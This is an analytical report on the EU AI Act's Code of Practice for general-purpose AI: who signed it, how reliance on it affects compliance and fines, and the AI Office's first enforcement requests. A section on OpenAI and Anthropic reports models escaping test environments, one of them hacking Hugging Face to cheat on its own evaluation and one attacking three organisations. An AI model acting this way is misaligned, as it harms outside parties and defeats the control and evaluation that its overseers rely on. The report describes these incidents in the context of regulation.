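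A year later Meta signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, while warning that too many labels could overwhelm people and add complexity for providers. PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can accept this code and reject the GPAI Code without contradiction, since the two cover different duties. The European Commission (2026) still listed Meta as a signatory of the labelling code on 18 November.

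Meta does not object to all voluntary commitments on frontier AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the US government in September 2026. The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls, and is part of a self-regulatory approach. Meta had not signed the GPAI Code by September 2026, possibly because the Code is backed by a law that carries fines.

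### The US government's criticism

On the day of the adequacy finding, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Vice President JD Vance had already attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris that February.

Taken literally, the accusation is wrong. Two American companies did not sign in full. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter it supported. At least eight of the 21 full signatories in September 2026 were American, but the same terms apply to European companies.

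The complaint is more reasonable when it is about the benefits that companies give up by not signing. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission intended this as an incentive, and it does put pressure on companies to sign. But the compulsion comes from the Act, which binds American providers on the EU market whether or not they sign the Code.

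### Absent companies

TechInformed noted in August 2025 that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still missing in September 2026. None is known to have made a public statement like Kaplan's, so it would be wrong to group them with Meta as companies that rejected the Code on stated grounds.

Their reasons are open to speculation. Alibaba and DeepSeek release many of their models openly, and the Transparency chapter offers little for models that fall under the Act's open-source exemption. A company might also doubt that it places a model on the EU market, or prefer to deal with the AI Office privately. The Commission names only signatories that consent, so a company could have signed without appearing on the public list, although this seems unlikely for a large developer that would want the credit.

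The three companies are also absent from the list for the content code, but Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, has signed that one, so not all Chinese companies avoid the EU's codes. Some American companies are also absent from the GPAI Code's list. Nvidia joined the White House accord and Apple develops its own models, but neither is on it.

### How much of the frontier the Code covers

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach. It fell by a quarter between April and August 2026, though no leading developer left. The six companies in the White House accord give a better, though rough, picture for the United States. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed the safety chapter, and Meta and Nvidia have signed none of it. In Europe, Mistral has signed the whole Code, while the largest gap in the Code's coverage is in China.

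Coverage for systemic risk is better than Meta's prominence in the debate might suggest. xAI signed only part of the code, but its signature counts fully here because it signed the chapter on systemic risk. The Commission's list does not identify which signatories have a systemic-risk model, however, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of those models the chapter covers.

The list of signatories also doesn't show how well each company behaves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the US. These five include full signatories, the partial signatory and the company that refused. The institute also found shared weaknesses, with frameworks sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits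 or clarity about who makes decisions. This evidence suggests that the prospect of binding rules may have mattered at least as much as signing the Code.

Two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since come under scrutiny, so the Commission evidently still questions companies that have signed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents. An investigation does not establish a breach, and it is disputed whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

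## What the finding changes for signatories and for others

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act. This mattered little in the first year, when the Commission could not yet fine GPAI providers, but it has mattered much more since the Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026.

### Reliance on the Code and the presumption of conformity

Article 53(4) covers the duties of all GPAI providers, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk, but their wording is otherwise nearly identical. Under both, a provider may "rely on codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

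Following the Code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Suppose the Commission suspects that a company tested a model too lightly. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to presume that it complied unless evidence showed otherwise. If it had followed the Code instead, it could offer that as evidence, but the Commission would not have to presume compliance.

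The gap is probably narrower in practice. The Commission has found that the Code covers the duties, so it would have to explain why a company that faithfully followed the Code still fell short. The company could also argue that the finding gave it a legitimate expectation, which EU courts protect in some circumstances. The Code's caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence weakens that argument.

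Providers' reliance on the Code also ends once a harmonised standard is published. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" it covers the duties, but the end of reliance has no such limit. On a literal reading, a standard on documentation alone could stop providers from relying on the Code for copyright. Applying the cut-off duty by duty makes much more sense. No harmonised standard for GPAI models seems to exist yet, so nobody has had to decide which reading applies.

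### An "approved" code without an approval

The Commission never approved this Code by implementing act. In July 2026 the legislators removed that procedure but left the phrase "approved code of practice" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). If "approved" keeps its original technical meaning, no code can now qualify.

The Commission considers a positive adequacy assessment enough for a code to count as approved, and the European Parliament and Council supported that reading in recital 41 of the amending regulation. A stricter reading would also be odd, because Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor providers' "adherence to approved codes of practice" and there would be no approved codes for that power to cover.

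On a strict reading, a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot change it, so no approved code exists and every provider, including signatories, has to show alternative adequate means. Even then, a signatory could present the Code as proof of compliance, because the permission to rely on a code does not contain the word "approved". Meta could argue that signatories have no special status, but it would still have to prove its own compliance.

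Latham & Watkins, by contrast, wrote in September 2025 that the Code "has general validity" through its endorsement. This seems wrong, because the original Article 56(6) tied general validity to an implementing act. The wording may just be loose, because the firm then describes the Code as one option for showing compliance.

No court has ruled on the question, but the Commission's reading will very likely prevail. The amendment entered into force six days before the Commission gained its power to fine, so a court would probably read "approved" in the light of recital 41.

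### Three providers, two duties

Comparing Google, xAI and Meta on two duties, having a copyright policy and managing systemic risk, shows the effect of the finding. Google represents the full signatories. Assume that each company has a model with systemic risk on the EU market. All three must prove their compliance to the Commission, acting through the AI Office, because the Commission has exclusive competence over GPAI models.

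| | Google (full signatory) | xAI (Safety and Security only) | Meta (non-signatory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Show that it follows the Copyright chapter | Show that its own policy satisfies the Act | Show that its own policy satisfies the Act |
| Systemic-risk management, Article 55(1) | Show that it follows the Safety and Security chapter | Show that it follows the Safety and Security chapter | Show that its own methods satisfy the Act |
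| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All three chapters | Safety and Security | None |

Google can show the AI Office that it does what the copyright chapter prescribes. According to Latham & Watkins, this includes designating people to oversee its copyright policy and not crawling pirate websites on a public EU list. When the Commission found the chapter adequate, it accepted that following robots.txt is a sound way to respect reservations of rights, so Google does not have to argue this.

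xAI gets no help from its partial signature here. The European Commission notes beside xAI's name on the list that it must use alternative adequate means for transparency and copyright, which puts it in the same position as Meta. If xAI's crawlers also follow robots.txt, that part of its case should be easy. If it detects reservations in some other way, it has to explain why its method works as well.

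The chapter offers little guidance on third-party datasets, so Google's advantage is smaller there. Google would have to justify its handling of these datasets largely on its own, much as xAI and Meta would.

On systemic risk, xAI is in the same position as Google, a full signatory. According to Latham & Watkins, signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must have a framework in place at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. Before release, they also send the AI Office a report on the model's design, its risk assessment and any available reports from external evaluators. Officials can compare these documents with the chapter's ten commitments. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI, also a full signatory, made this comparison publicly shortly before enforcement began.

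Meta has to show that its own procedures satisfy Article 55(1), which is much shorter than the Code. It could copy the Code's method without signing, and the Commission could hardly reject the same method it accepts from Google. For example, if signatories may define their own tiers of acceptable risk, Meta presumably may too. But Meta has to justify each part of its system, and it cannot know in advance which parts the Commission will accept.

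The European Commission warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's lifecycle. It said this is because the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply. For signatories, the Commission said it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code.

Asking non-signatories for a gap analysis against the Code could make the Code binding in practice. Latham & Watkins expected the AI Office to look for comparable standards from non-signatories, but argued that holding them to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. That seems right, but a gap analysis is still a reasonable way to organise a discussion, provided that the Commission accepts a gap when the company meets the legal duty by other means.

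### How commitments count towards a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion.

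The Commission can fine a provider only if it has intentionally or negligently breached the Act, ignored a request for information, answered one misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to take measures the Commission has requested. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has infringed the Act only if it has also failed in the underlying legal duty.

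When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as commitments made in codes of practice. Latham & Watkins read this as a possible reason for a lower fine, and the Commission has encouraged that expectation. However, the article does not specify whether such commitments should lower or raise the fine. A company that carried out most of its commitments in good faith has a strong case for leniency, but one that signed and then disregarded them may have made its position worse, because the Code set out in detail what it had to do.

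xAI's commitments could help it in a case about systemic risk, but hardly in one about copyright. Meta has none under the Code, but it could still earn credit in another way. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which can make them binding. Article 101 puts these alongside commitments in a code.

The Commission promised to treat signatories that needed time to implement the Code as acting in good faith. It gave up little by doing so in the first year, because it could not have fined them before 2 August 2026 anyway. It justified the promise on the grounds that the Code had only recently been published, which becomes a weaker reason as time passes.

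Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extra time applies by model rather than by company, so Meta and Google both get it, but only for their older models. Frontier developers replace their models often, so the extra time mainly helps with older models still in circulation.

Adherence to the Code may also help providers outside the Commission's proceedings. The Act gives individuals no dedicated right to damages, but they may sue under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Latham & Watkins suggest that the records a provider keeps under the Code could help it defend itself against such claims.

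### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers three weeks after it got them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers a "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests to Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not answer,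 the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients. Without the names, it is hard to tell whether the Commission treated signatories more gently, but how it chose companies gives some clues.

On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, whether or not they had signed the Code. The duty to publish the summary is outside the Code, so signing the Code could not have helped much. The public list had only 21 full signatories, so at least ten of the recipients had probably not signed the Copyright chapter.

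On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission did not send a request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter report regularly to the AI Office, so they may be over-represented among the providers that received no request. That would be consistent with the promise of fewer requests, but Virkkunen did not give signing as a reason.

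Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If the Office does expect this, it is going slightly beyond the Act, which requires non-signatories to satisfy Articles 53 and 55, not the chapters. However, one lawyer's paraphrase is weak evidence of the Office's position.

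### The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

The only companies publicly known to have received requests are OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them was OpenAI's flagship model and that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

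The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

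In October it sent both companies requests about the attacks. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk reported in November that it also asked about evidence that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

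On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither formal proceedings nor a fine.

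The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The exemption seems less likely to apply to a model that was already on the EU market when it escaped, as a company's flagship model may well have been.

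Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories undertake to mitigate systemic risks along the entire model lifecycle, so the Commission could argue that the incidents fall within their commitments. If the exemption applies, the Commission still cannot fine them for breaking a commitment that goes beyond the Act. If the exemption does not apply, the Commission can measure OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct against a detailed list of undertakings, whereas it would have much less to measure Meta's conduct against in the same situation.

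### The people who do the checking

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people as enforcement began, according to Stan. That is a small team for checking the most capable models of the world's largest technology companies, even if other parts of the Office help. Legislators seem to have seen the problem. In recital 29 of the July 2026 amendment, they called on the Commission to give the Office enough money, technical resources and permanent expert staff, but they gave no figures.

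The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The Office could use these channels to learn things about a provider that the provider would not report itself.

The shortage of staff probably makes the Code more attractive to the Commission, because reports that follow one structure are quicker to compare than each company's own account of alternative means of compliance. But each company chooses what to put in its report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to enforce the Code fully, although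 it can do so only indirectly, through the duties in the Act.

### Interpreting and revising the Code

Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. There they can discuss unclear terms with the people who will judge their compliance. Meta presumably has no seat, but any understanding reached there could also shape what the AI Office expects of Meta. One risk is that signatories might persuade the AI Office to interpret the Code leniently.

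The Commission has begun to publish material on interpretation as well. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, deals with Safety Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. Under that measure, signatories must allocate four responsibilities:

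- overseeing risk
- owning it, which means managing it directly
- supporting and monitoring those who manage it
- providing assurance that the system works

The report interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, as an EU court would interpret a law, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It does not bind the AI Office or the signatories, but a company that follows the detailed checklist at the end will find it easier to defend its choices. Article 55 does not mention these four roles, so Meta can organise itself differently if its arrangement manages the risks.

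The Commission and the Board must also monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives. Little of this work is public so far. The Board discussed AI literacy, prohibited practices and many other topics at its meeting on 18 November 2026, but Uuk's account of the meeting mentions no evaluation of the Code. The requests for information may be a better source of evidence, because they show the AI Office where companies' practices fall short.

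The findings could inform the AI Office's first two-yearly review, due by July 2027, just before the extra time for older models runs out. The European Commission gives technological change, new risks and experience with applying the Act as reasons for updating the text, and says the AI Office may propose a streamlined procedure. Signatories that decline to sign a new version would still have their commitments to the 2025 text, but the Commission has not said whether these would count as adherence once a newer code exists.
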